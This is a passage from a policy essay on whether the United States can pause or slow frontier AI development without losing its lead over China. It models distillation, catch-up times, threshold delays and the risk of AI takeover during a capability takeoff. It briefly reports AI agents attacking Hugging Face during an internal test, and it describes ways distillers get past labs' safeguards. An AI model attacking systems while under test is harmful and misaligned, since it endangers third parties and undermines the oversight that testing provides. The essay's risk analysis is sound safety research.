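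Original research would keep followers close only if they innovated faster than the leader. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both think this unlikely, because testing new ideas takes compute and the leader has more of it. The leader also pays better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. And Chinese laboratories publish many of their best ideas, which helps American companies too.

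On this evidence, Chinese developers would probably advance more slowly during an American pause than they do now, but they would not necessarily stop. They have good researchers and a lot of chips, so they could reach the leader's level and then go past it, which is where the water-skier comparison fails.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may show how much distillation helps followers, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to truly surpass Claude. Another report attributed the ban to fear of angering the White House. If ByteDance keeps pace with its Chinese rivals under the ban, IFP's 6.5 months will look too high.

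### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk applies these estimates to pacing and delayed releases. It expects pacing, through limits on compute or automated research, to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

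The formula that fits IFP's numbers gives a rough estimate of the loss. The table shows the long-run lead, in months, that each ratio would support if distillation always had the same effect as quadrupling China's chips.

| American compute advantage | Lead with distillation | Lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 8 to 1 | 3.25 | 9.75 |
| 4 to 1 | 0 | 6.5 |

Halving American compute shortens the American lead by about three months, and cutting it to a quarter eliminates the lead. The second estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy. If distillation instead closes half of whatever gap there is, a lead of 3.25 months remains after the larger cut. The table also shows that if the United States could end distillation completely, its companies could give up three-quarters of their compute and still be 6.5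 months ahead.

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how research speed depends on compute. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could therefore cut its research compute to its Chinese rival's level and match the rival's speed. It could also use twice as much as the rival, pull away slowly, and use the rest of its compute for safety and security.

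Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. According to Hindustan Times, America's tech giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, which partly answers the objection. A harder problem is that Parrack expects the compute advantage to become more valuable as AI does more of the research, but several pacing proposals would limit that use of AI. An American company under such a limit would have chips it couldn't use to speed up research, while a Chinese company with no limit could use all of its chips. His argument therefore works better for a cap on compute than for a ban on automated research.

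Delaying releases affects the American lead by limiting drafting, in which Chinese developers learn from released American models. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American companies keep each finished model private for six extra months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably hold and might even widen. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies.

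Delaying a release slows followers only to the extent that they depend on new releases. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is right, a delay would not slow them much. They could also keep learning from models already on the market, and thieves could still steal the weights of an unreleased model.

### What anti-distillation measures have achieved

American companies have already begun to cut off distillation without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, run automatic filters to spot mass copying, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse as attempts at distillation. It says early evidence suggests these steps have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden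 reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

These figures come from the companies themselves and measure lost data, not lost capability. A 90 per cent cut to 180 million messages still leaves 18 million, more than the 16 million Anthropic complained about in February. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 per cent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion and a 99 per cent cut with 1 billion, so the two ends of Anthropic's range could have different effects. Matching a current frontier model probably takes far more data than copying R1, so the defences may be more effective than this comparison suggests.

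Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards". A grey market in China already resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of the sellers also sell logs of their users' questions and answers as training data. Such logs are hard to stop because they come from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

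The defences are weakest in coding. When Claude works as a coding agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees every action even if the model's reasoning is hidden. The tests show which solutions worked, and a follower can train on those. In ChinaTalk's view, China has gained the most from following US labs in coding, and is closest to the United States there. Coding may also be the skill that matters most for safety, because AI research and hacking are both mostly software work.

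If the defences hold, some followers may end up stronger in the long run. Zhang's reason for the ban at ByteDance was that copying keeps a company in second place. Developers who can no longer copy will have to build their own data and training systems, which they will need to overtake the leaders.

### Widening the lead before slowing down

Anthropic wants the United States to increase its lead through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. Its *2028* paper, published in May 2026, says that acting now may "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic argues that a close race pressures companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects China to be more willing to engage on safety when the United States is well ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because they would hold back its competitors,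 but that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

The paper doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better".

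Qian thinks the worry about China catching up is mostly psychological. China has been months behind on benchmarks for the past year, yet commentators keep describing it as closing the gap. When benchmarks don't support the fear, people cite something else, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips and memory, and extra power doesn't supply them. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

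Her evidence is anecdotal, but public statements fit it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". That lead is about as large as most of the estimates, and he treated it as a reason to hurry. In Amodei's 2025 example, the United States spends six months of a two-year lead on safety, which shows that a supporter of widening the lead can at least say how much of it to use that way. A government could do the same and commit in advance to slow down once the lead reaches a stated size. Without such a commitment, Qian's prediction seems more likely to come true than Anthropic's.

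How the lead grows also affects how long crossing the danger threshold can be delayed. In the earlier example, the leader is 12 months from the threshold and the follower is 18 months away. If chip controls push the follower back to month 24, the leader can pause for 12 months instead of six, and nobody has to cross before month 24. If the leader instead doubles its own speed, it can also pause for 12 months, but only because it reaches the threshold sooner, in month 6. The follower still arrives in month 18.

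That might be a worthwhile trade for someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that safety researchers learn more from more capable models. But it gains no time before the follower crosses, and it even shortens that time, because a faster leader gives its followers better models to copy. The follower might cross in month 15 instead of 18, so racing would lose three of the months it was supposed to gain.

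## How long a leader stays ahead after it stops or slows

A follower that relies on the leader's progress would slow down once the leader stopped, but the argument against pausing treats the follower's arrival date as fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, calculates how much the follower would slow down. The basic result takes only a few lines of algebra.

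### What "lead" can mean

A pause changes only some measures of a lead. The capability gap, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the calendar lag, in months, are both measured on a single day, so neither depends on what happens afterward.

The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower drew level. It equals the calendar lag only if the follower keeps up its speed after the leader stops advancing.

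The most important quantity for safety is the threshold delay, which is how much later the first developer crosses the danger threshold than the leader would have if it had continued. It depends partly on how long the follower takes to get from the level where the leader stopped to the threshold, with no one to copy. Gan calculates catch-up times, and the threshold delay can be calculated from the same equations in one more step.

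### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan splits the follower's speed into two parts:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + d\,G$$

Here $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research in points per month, $G$ is the capability gap, and $d$ is the share of the gap that drafting closes each month. If $d$ is 10 per cent, a follower 10 points behind gains 1 point a month by copying, while a follower 2 points behind gains 0.2 points.

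Suppose the follower is keeping pace when the leader stops, so the gap has been steady at $G_0$. The calendar lag $L$ is the time the follower needs to cover that gap at its present speed:

$$L = \frac{G_0}{a + d\,G_0}$$

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. Own research removes a fixed amount each month, and drafting removes a fixed share of what is left:

$$G'(t) = -a - d\,G(t), \qquad G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{d}\right)e^{-dt} - \frac{a}{d}$$

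The follower draws level when $G(t)$ reaches zero. Writing $u = dG_0/a$ for the ratio of drafting to own research at the moment the leader stops, the catch-up time is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{d}$$

Nobody knows $d$ or the true size of the gap, but dividing by the lag removes both:

$$\frac{T}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises without limit as drafting becomes more important. For a six-month lag it gives these catch-up times:

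| Share of the follower's progress that comes from drafting | Drafting relative to own research ($u$) | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 months |
| 25% | 0.33 | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 4 | 12 months |

Every follower in the table starts six months behind and, whatever its drafting share, is moving as fast as the leader on the day the leader stops. A follower with a higher drafting share gets more of that speed from copying the leader, so it slows more when there is less to copy.

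A fully independent follower would catch up in six months. In that time, the 80 per cent follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap, but it slows to less than half its original speed and needs another six months to close the rest.

### The delay before anyone crosses the threshold

Suppose the leader stops three months short of the danger threshold and never restarts. A fully independent follower needs six months to reach the leader's level and three more to reach the threshold, so it crosses in month 9. The leader would have crossed in month 3, so the pause gains six months, as the original argument implies.

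The follower that gets 80 per cent of its progress from drafting takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. After that it has only its own research, which runs at a fifth of the leader's old speed, so the remaining progress, which would have taken the leader three months, takes the follower 15. It crosses the threshold in month 27, two years later than the leader would have without the pause.

In general, if the leader stops with $D$ months of work left before the threshold and everyone's research speed is constant, the delay is

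$$\text{threshold delay} = T + u\,D$$

The same pause gains 11 months if half of the follower's progress comes from drafting, and about 8 months if a quarter does. Because of the second term, stopping earlier also gains more time. If the leader stops six months short instead of three, a follower that gets 80 per cent of its progress from drafting arrives three years late.

Constant speed is a generous assumption, because AI now does part of the research and companies keep buying chips. In Gan's full model, computing power doubles every six months and better models make research more productive. Gan does not report a threshold delay, but his published parameters imply a delay of about 18 months for a follower that relies on drafting about as heavily. The delay for the independent follower stays at six months.

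Only a leader that lets itself be overtaken can achieve a delay that long. A government that insists on staying ahead has to restart when the follower catches up, after about 12 months. Its pause then gains about a year if development runs at constant speed, and slightly less if the leader added chips during the pause. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that a laboratory that restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped passes through each later level faster than it would have without the pause. In the full model, a leader that stops for 12 months with three months of work left before the threshold finishes that work in about a month and a half.

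A leader that is overtaken may also regain the lead. In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months with 18 months of work left before AI surpasses human experts in every field. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year. When the leader restarts, it has so much more compute that it finishes the remaining work in under four months, before the follower does. Regaining the lead would help little if the follower had already crossed the danger threshold in the second year, as it does in the example above.

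### Where the 12 months comes from

The 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model is an input, taken from a judgement in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. Because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, it estimates that China would take "approximately a year to catch up" if the United States halted. The group gives no calculation for either figure.

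The estimate of 4 to 8 months agrees with Epoch AI's measurements, which put Chinese developers seven months behind on average. Other estimates of the lead are similar but span a wider range. *Why America Wins*, an earlier AI Futures Project piece, puts China 3 to 6 months behind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a leading company 2 to 9 months to use for safety work, and *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* has rivals overtaking it within 1 to 12 months. These four estimates are not independent, because Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario behind that roadmap. The 12-month catch-up time, however, has no measurement behind it, because no leader has ever stopped.

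Gan sets the follower's own speed and its drafting rate so that his model reproduces a six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. With those settings, the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from drafting. Gan describes that share as "model-implied rather than directly measured". The 81 per cent depends on the 12-month target, so citing either figure as evidence for the other would be circular.

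The inferred share also varies a lot across the AI Futures Project's range for the lag. The table uses Gan's constant-speed formula with a fixed catch-up time of 12 months, and shows the delay for a threshold three months away.

| Assumed lag | Drafting share that a 12-month catch-up time requires | Threshold delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 59 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 24 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 16 months |

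Counterintuitively, a smaller lag gives a longer delay here, because a follower that is only four months behind but still needs a year to catch up must be doing almost no research of its own, and would take years to go any further. The 59-month figure is not believable for companies that publish original research and own a lot of chips. It shows that the threshold delay is of little use as a number when the catch-up time is a guess.

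### A check against compute

Gan's model allows a rough check on the 12-month figure. In the model, as in Parrack's estimate, research speed rises with the square root of compute. The fitted follower does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, a disadvantage of 58 to 1.

Most published estimates of the American advantage are much smaller than that. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 to 1, and Parrack, comparing single laboratories, puts it at 3.5 to 1. Gan also runs the model for followers that do more of their own research but still lag by six months. The compute ratios in the table follow from his square-root assumption. The threshold delays follow from his parameters and again assume a threshold three months away.

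| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's initial progress from drafting | Catch-up time | Threshold delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 (Gan's baseline) | 81% | 12 months | 18 months |
| 14 to 1 | 61% | 9.1 months | 12 months |
| 6 to 1 | 41% | 7.6 months | 9 months |
| 2 to 1 | 0% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 to 1 | 0% | 4.4 months | 4 months |

The catch-up time would be a little over nine months at 16 to 1 and about seven months at 3.5 to 1. The estimate that distillation is worth as much to China as four times as many chips gives a similar result. Under the square-root rule, four times the chips doubles the follower's speed, so distillation would supply half of its progress, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.3 months.

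These checks assume that Chinese laboratories get as much research out of each chip as American ones do. If they get less, because they pay less for talent or struggle with Huawei's software, catching up takes longer. Copied methods and cheap training data would also add to the catch-up time. Even so, 7 to 9 months fits the available evidence on compute better than 12, and the corresponding threshold delay is roughly 8 to 12 months, which is still longer than the lag itself.

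The bottom row of the table needs some explanation, since a follower six months behind catches up in less than six months. The leader covered those six months of progress with the smaller stock of chips it had at the time. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so research capacity grew by about 41 per cent over the period. A follower with the leader's present compute covers the same ground with more capacity than the leader had, and keeps adding chips as it goes. For a follower that does not draft, Gan gives the exact time:

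$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1 + \frac{1-e^{-\gamma L}}{\kappa}\right]$$

Research capacity grows at a rate $\gamma$ of about 5.8 per cent a month, and $\kappa$ is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's. If the follower is six months behind and has equal capacity ($\kappa = 1$), it catches up 4.4 months after the leader stops.

No Chinese company has as much compute as the leader today, but a national project that pooled China's chips might. AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and China as a whole 15 per cent. It thinks China could catch up or take the lead if it pooled its share better than the United States does. An American halt might persuade China to try.

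### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that keeps moving gives the follower something to copy, but it also keeps moving away. If the leader advances at a steady speed $v$, the gap drifts towards the level at which the two effects balance:

$$G^* = \frac{v-a}{d}$$

If $v$ is at least $a$, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. The leader only has to match the follower's own research speed to stay ahead, because drafting stops helping the follower as the gap closes. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes first.

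The constant-speed follower that gets 80 per cent of its progress from drafting would move at a fifth of the leader's full speed on its own, so the leader could slow to that speed and stay ahead indefinitely. Under the original argument, a leader 12 months from the threshold with a six-month lead could slow only to two-thirds of full speed.

The lead would shrink considerably, though. If the leader ran at half speed, the capability gap would settle at 2.25 months of full-speed progress, down from six. The calendar lag would fall by only a quarter, from six months to four and a half, because the leader would take twice as long to make the same progress. The catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop before being caught, would fall by more than 40 per cent, from 12 months to about seven. Tracking only the calendar lag would therefore understate the loss.

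In Gan's full model, a leader moving at full speed spends half of its compute on capability research. It can slow to the minimum speed needed to stay ahead by cutting that to about 0.86 per cent of its compute, provided the follower's compute grows no faster than its own. If it cuts to 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

That floor depends on the same doubtful compute advantage of 58 to 1. If the leader's real advantage is 16 to 1, the floor rises to about 3 per cent, and at 3.5 to 1 it is about 14 per cent. Those would still be very deep cuts from 50 per cent, but a leader at the floor has no margin. In Gan's simulation of a leader just below it, the follower draws level as the leader finishes, nearly four years after the start, and the catch-up time has fallen to almost nothing by then. A government that wants to be able to stop completely later, for instance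 after an alarming test result, would have to run faster than the minimum.

Measures against the follower would lengthen the catch-up time, but partial measures would do so only modestly. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, a 10 per cent cut in drafting and a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving the drafting rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Ending drafting altogether on the day of the halt would raise it to about 20 months, according to Gan's formula for a follower that does not draft. Eliminating the second half of drafting therefore adds more time than eliminating the first, so a defence that stops only half of it gains less than half of the possible delay.

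### What would break the result

The extra months come from assuming that drafting fades in proportion to the gap. It would not fade that way for a follower with a backlog of untested ideas, perhaps a year's worth of American papers, model outputs and training tricks that it has not had the chips or staff to try. If that backlog keeps drafting at full strength for nine months after the halt, the follower draws level in month 6 and crosses the threshold in month 9. In that case the original argument is right, and the two-year delay shrinks to six months.

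Some copied knowledge may stay useful indefinitely. A follower that has learned how to run large-scale reinforcement learning can keep applying the method with more chips and surpass the leader's frozen model without copying anything further. In Gan's equation, this would count as own research. Past drafting would then have raised the follower's own speed, and a halt could not reverse that.

Leaders that stop may also keep supplying followers with ideas. The AI Futures Project wants American companies to spend up to a quarter of their compute on safety research and to publish most of the code and results, so that they have no incentive to disguise capability research as safety work. Its forecast assumes that this research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, and Chinese developers could read what is published. A company could also keep releasing models it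 finished before the halt, which would give followers new outputs to train on for months.

If thieves took the leader's best model on the day it stopped, the catch-up time would fall to zero, but the pause could still delay the threshold. The 80 per cent follower would start from the leader's level and, at its own speed, need 15 months to reach a threshold the leader would have reached in three. The pause would gain 12 months instead of 24. An independent follower with the stolen model would cross the threshold in month 3, when the leader would have, so the pause would gain nothing. Like Parrack, the AI Futures Project sees the risk of theft as a reason to slow down while security improves, and it thinks this could even leave the United States with a larger lead at the levels that matter.

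The result also holds only if every developer worth copying stops. If one American company halts and the others carry on, Chinese developers can copy the others and barely slow down.

The idea that copying closes a fixed share of the gap comes from growth economics. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares it with a logistic rule, under which a country that starts too far behind lacks the skills to absorb what the leader knows and can fall further back. In a later version, Benhabib (2003) reports that data on countries from 1960 to 1995 support the logistic rule. Which rule holds probably makes little difference for a developer a few months behind, because it already has the skills to copy. If anything, under the logistic rule it would catch up slightly sooner than Gan's formula predicts, since it would get better at absorbing the leader's ideas as the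 gap narrowed. The logistic rule matters more for developers years behind, who might gain much less from the leader's progress than a fixed share implies.

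## What the months gained are worth

A delay helps only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. How much it helps depends on which dangers continue during a pause and on how fast safety researchers learn.

### State hazard and step hazard

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs two kinds of risk, a distinction it credits to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk from keeping a model of a given capability in use. It builds up over time, since a misaligned model that runs for two months has about twice as many chances to do harm as one that runs for one month. Step hazard is the risk from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. This risk grows with the gain in capability and is the same whether that gain takes a month or a year.

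A pause stops training, so it stops step hazard while it lasts. The developer still runs its current model, so state hazard continues. When training resumes, the developer still has to take every step it postponed. If nobody learned anything during the pause, and development then continued as it would have without one, the pause would have added risk.

Learning is therefore what makes a pause worthwhile. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models, as a stock that protects every later model:

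$$\text{monthly hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The best model has capability $F$, which rises at speed $\dot{F}$. The state hazard is $h$, the step hazard per unit of capability is $k$, and $S$ is safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves both hazards at every capability level from then on. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to $H = 1.386$.

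### How much risk one month removes

The numbers in Gan's model start from an AI Futures Project example of the takeoff, the period between the Automated Coder (AI that can fully automate software engineering) and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk could fall to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

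Gan adds his own assumptions that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the leader crosses in the last three months. He also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute, would produce the 40 per cent outcome. This requires each month of research to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

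AI Futures gave the 40 per cent figure for a system of risk caps, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. His model can't confirm that a year's pause takes the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, because he built that result in. It is more useful for comparing one month with another and for finding which assumptions matter.

The value of a month's pause is the hazard it removes from the future minus the hazard of waiting:

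$$v = mA - w$$

Here $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead, $m$ is the knowledge gained per month and $w$ is the state hazard of the current model. At the start of the takeoff, $A$ is 1.386, $m$ is 0.086 and $w$ is 0.002, so gaining a month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

If the developer also moves its capability-research compute into safety, a month saves 0.255, and the probability falls to about 68 per cent. Safety research then has 11 times its usual compute but progresses only 2.16 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

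A month gained is worth less if the risk is lower to begin with. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 25 per cent and the rate of learning is the same, the first month of an ordinary pause lowers it by about two percentage points, and a full year lowers it to 10 per cent.

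The results depend most on the rate of learning, which nobody has measured. Gan asks whether a government could promise both to cap the risk at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any protection, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company puts all its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17, which fits into the 30 months available (an 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay). If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

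In his plan, the company spends a year only on safety research, then develops at the original pace and puts all its spare compute into safety. The plan needs a productivity of 69 per cent. At that level it leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months.

### Early or late

AI Futures would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when it thinks moving too fast is more dangerous and time is "much more valuable" because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the time they gain comes while AI capabilities are still low.

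In Gan's baseline, the early months are worth more. The table applies his formula to a 12-month pause in which capability-research compute moves to safety. After the pause, the leader develops at the same pace as it would have without one.

| Month of takeoff when the pause starts | Risk already run by then | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15% |
| 12 | 15% | 31% |
| 15 | 29% | 50% |
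| 16.7 | 47% | 75% |
| 17.5 | 62% | 91% |

A pause that starts after month 16.7 raises the total risk, however long it lasts. The cutoff is month 15.9 with ordinary safety research and month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers.

Delaying a pause is harmful for two reasons. First, the leader runs some of the risk before the pause begins. If the pause started in month 15, there would be a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it removed all remaining danger. Second, the model the leader holds carries a state hazard, which is about 13 per cent a month by month 16.7.

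A paused developer may not have to run that risk. AI Futures wants companies that catch a model misbehaving to withdraw it from use until they have good safeguards. If a developer could do that and still study the model at no risk, the pause starting in month 15 would leave 36 per cent instead of 50. But studying a powerful model means running it, which can be dangerous even in internal tests, as when agents taking one attacked Hugging Face. A withdrawn model would also be less help with safety research, which is much of the reason for waiting.

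The case for a late pause is stronger if early lessons go out of date. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. The best time for a year's pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start. Tripling productivity alone doesn't move the best date. Both changes seem plausible, but together they favour a pause around the middle of the takeoff rather than the end, and it lowers the risk by only three percentage points compared with pausing at the start.

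The two sides disagree less than this suggests. AI Futures is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder, which is month 0 in Gan's model, and some of its members would begin today. It also worries that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or miss the right time to start. The two sides disagree about how to spread the delay after the Automated Coder.

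### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supports an even later pause. In many scenarios, he recommends moving quickly to AGI (AI with general human-level ability), then pausing briefly before full deployment. He argues that safety researchers will probably make moderate progress before AGI exists, because they don't know which algorithms it will use. Once they have the system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by several years at the earlier rate and eventually very slow progress.

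Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that, for many combinations of risk and learning speed, the best pause lasts months or a small number of years. The pauses are this short partly because his model counts only the interests of people alive today. 170,000 of them die every day, and he assumes that successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, so many people would die during a pause even if it made AI safer. In a note to the forum version, he says he had meant to work out the timing that minimises existential risk as well, but left it for future work. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction would accept a longer pause than he recommends.

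In Bostrom's model, holding a finished AGI also does little harm. The main harm is that people go on dying at the usual rate, whereas in Gan's model the AGI itself may cause the catastrophe while researchers study it. Bostrom does consider a case in which the world becomes more dangerous and death rates double at that stage, and the best pause is then shorter.

Bostrom also has a version with safety tests, in which the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. This policy does better than a launch date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results. But the model doesn't include followers, and a developer with followers can wait for good results only while it still has some of its lead.

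### Slowing down late with a follower close behind

A follower makes late slowing riskier. In Gan's model of two countries, where the leader has the same 75 per cent baseline risk, the risk of global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. He then applies two rules that AI Futures has proposed for American companies. One caps monthly risk, and the other lets companies use only older models for AI research. Without the follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the model rule lowers it to 68 per cent. With the follower racing, global risk rises from 80 per cent to 97 per cent under the cap and 87 per cent under the model rule.

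Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff. The leader then spends longer at high capability, where its own models are dangerous, and the follower has time to catch up with unrestrained models. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 per cent in the race to 47 per cent under the cap and 36 per cent under the model rule. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research compute to safety work, global risk falls to 29 per cent.

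These figures don't show that every late slowdown would backfire. Gan gives each rule one setting and has the leader stick to it, while AI Futures would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best pause starts in month 14.8, which isn't immediate but is still in the first half of the takeoff, and leaves a 49 per cent risk.

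AI Futures acknowledges that when theft and distillation are hard to stop, slowing early has the advantage of leaving competitors only weaker models to copy.

### Would safety research stall?

Critics of a pause have argued since 2023 that safety researchers need new models to work on. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model and seeing how it fails. If the best model stays the same, they may run out of useful experiments or solve problems that later models don't have.

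Amodei's change of mind partly answers this objection, since he now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Bostrom's phases suggest that research would slow gradually rather than stop. If he is right, the objection is serious for a pause of many years, but a pause of up to a year that began just after AGI arrived would fall within the period of fast progress. Followers are unlikely to allow the leader much more than a year anyway.

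The objection applies more strongly to a pause before the important systems exist. In Gan's model, if half of the early lessons no longer apply by the end of the takeoff, a one-year pause at the start, with compute moved to safety, leaves a risk of about 31 per cent instead of 15 per cent. That is a large loss, but the pause still removes more than half of the original risk.

### What happens to the idle compute

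Companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause, so progress afterwards could be much faster than it would have been without one. In Gan's model, a leader that stops for a year restarts with four times the compute. AI Futures calls unused compute "dry tinder", but it worries about this more with international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse, than with a domestic pause.

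Gan finds that the extra compute can lower risk even if safety researchers learn nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent, because the leader later spends less time at each dangerous level. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the hazard of waiting outweighs this benefit.

But Gan's result assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability rises, and critics worry about how fast it rises. A company that trains several generations of models in a few weeks has little time to test any of them. Gan acknowledges that rushing could make the pause counterproductive if doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly step hazard.

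However, the leader doesn't have to rush after a pause. After a year's pause, it could follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety or customers. But it would have to accept that limit just when a follower might have caught up, so a government that orders a pause should decide in advance how fast companies may develop AI afterwards.

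### What three, six or twelve months could do

The table uses Gan's formula to compare pauses at the start of the takeoff. Each calculation starts from a 75 per cent risk, leaves out the follower, and assumes the leader returns to its original pace after the pause instead of rushing.

| What happens during the pause | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-research compute moves to safety | 55% | 37% | 15% |
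| Safety research continues as usual | 66% | 57% | 40% |
| All compute serves customers | 71% | 66% | 57% |
| Compute moves to safety, but learning stops after three months | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| Nobody learns anything | 75% | 75% | 76% |

The third row improves because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, companies learn from watching the models they have already deployed.

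How the leader uses its compute during a pause can matter as much as how long the pause lasts. A six-month pause with the compute moved to safety leaves slightly less risk than a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause achieves only about what the table shows for six months. In the last two rows, which represent the stalled-research objection, a longer pause gains nothing, but an early one does little harm because the model the leader is holding is not yet very dangerous.

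On Bostrom's account, three months with a finished AGI could capture much of the initial burst of safety progress. Six months would add some of the fast progress that follows, and twelve would add most of that fast progress. A leader can use those months only if it reaches AGI with at least that much of its lead left and can study the system without losing control of it. Neither Bostrom nor AI Futures says how much risk a late pause of a given length would remove.

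## Second-place developers, open-weight releases and the tail

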